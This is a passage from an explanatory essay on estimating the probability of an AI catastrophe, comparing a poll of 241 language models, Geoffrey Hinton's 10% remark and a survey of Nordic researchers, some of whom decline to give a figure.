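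Agreement on a figure doesn't make it accurate, either. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers' were, but the models had probably been trained on much the same texts, including reports of the surveys. Surveys, experts or similar sources appeared in 18% of their explanations. People may also repeat familiar figures. According to International Business Times, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

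Some experts decline to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said far too little is known to make an estimate. This third group hasn't said the catastrophe is impossible, and its members can regard it as a risk without knowing how large it is, like the man who knows only that Knight's urn contains red and black balls.
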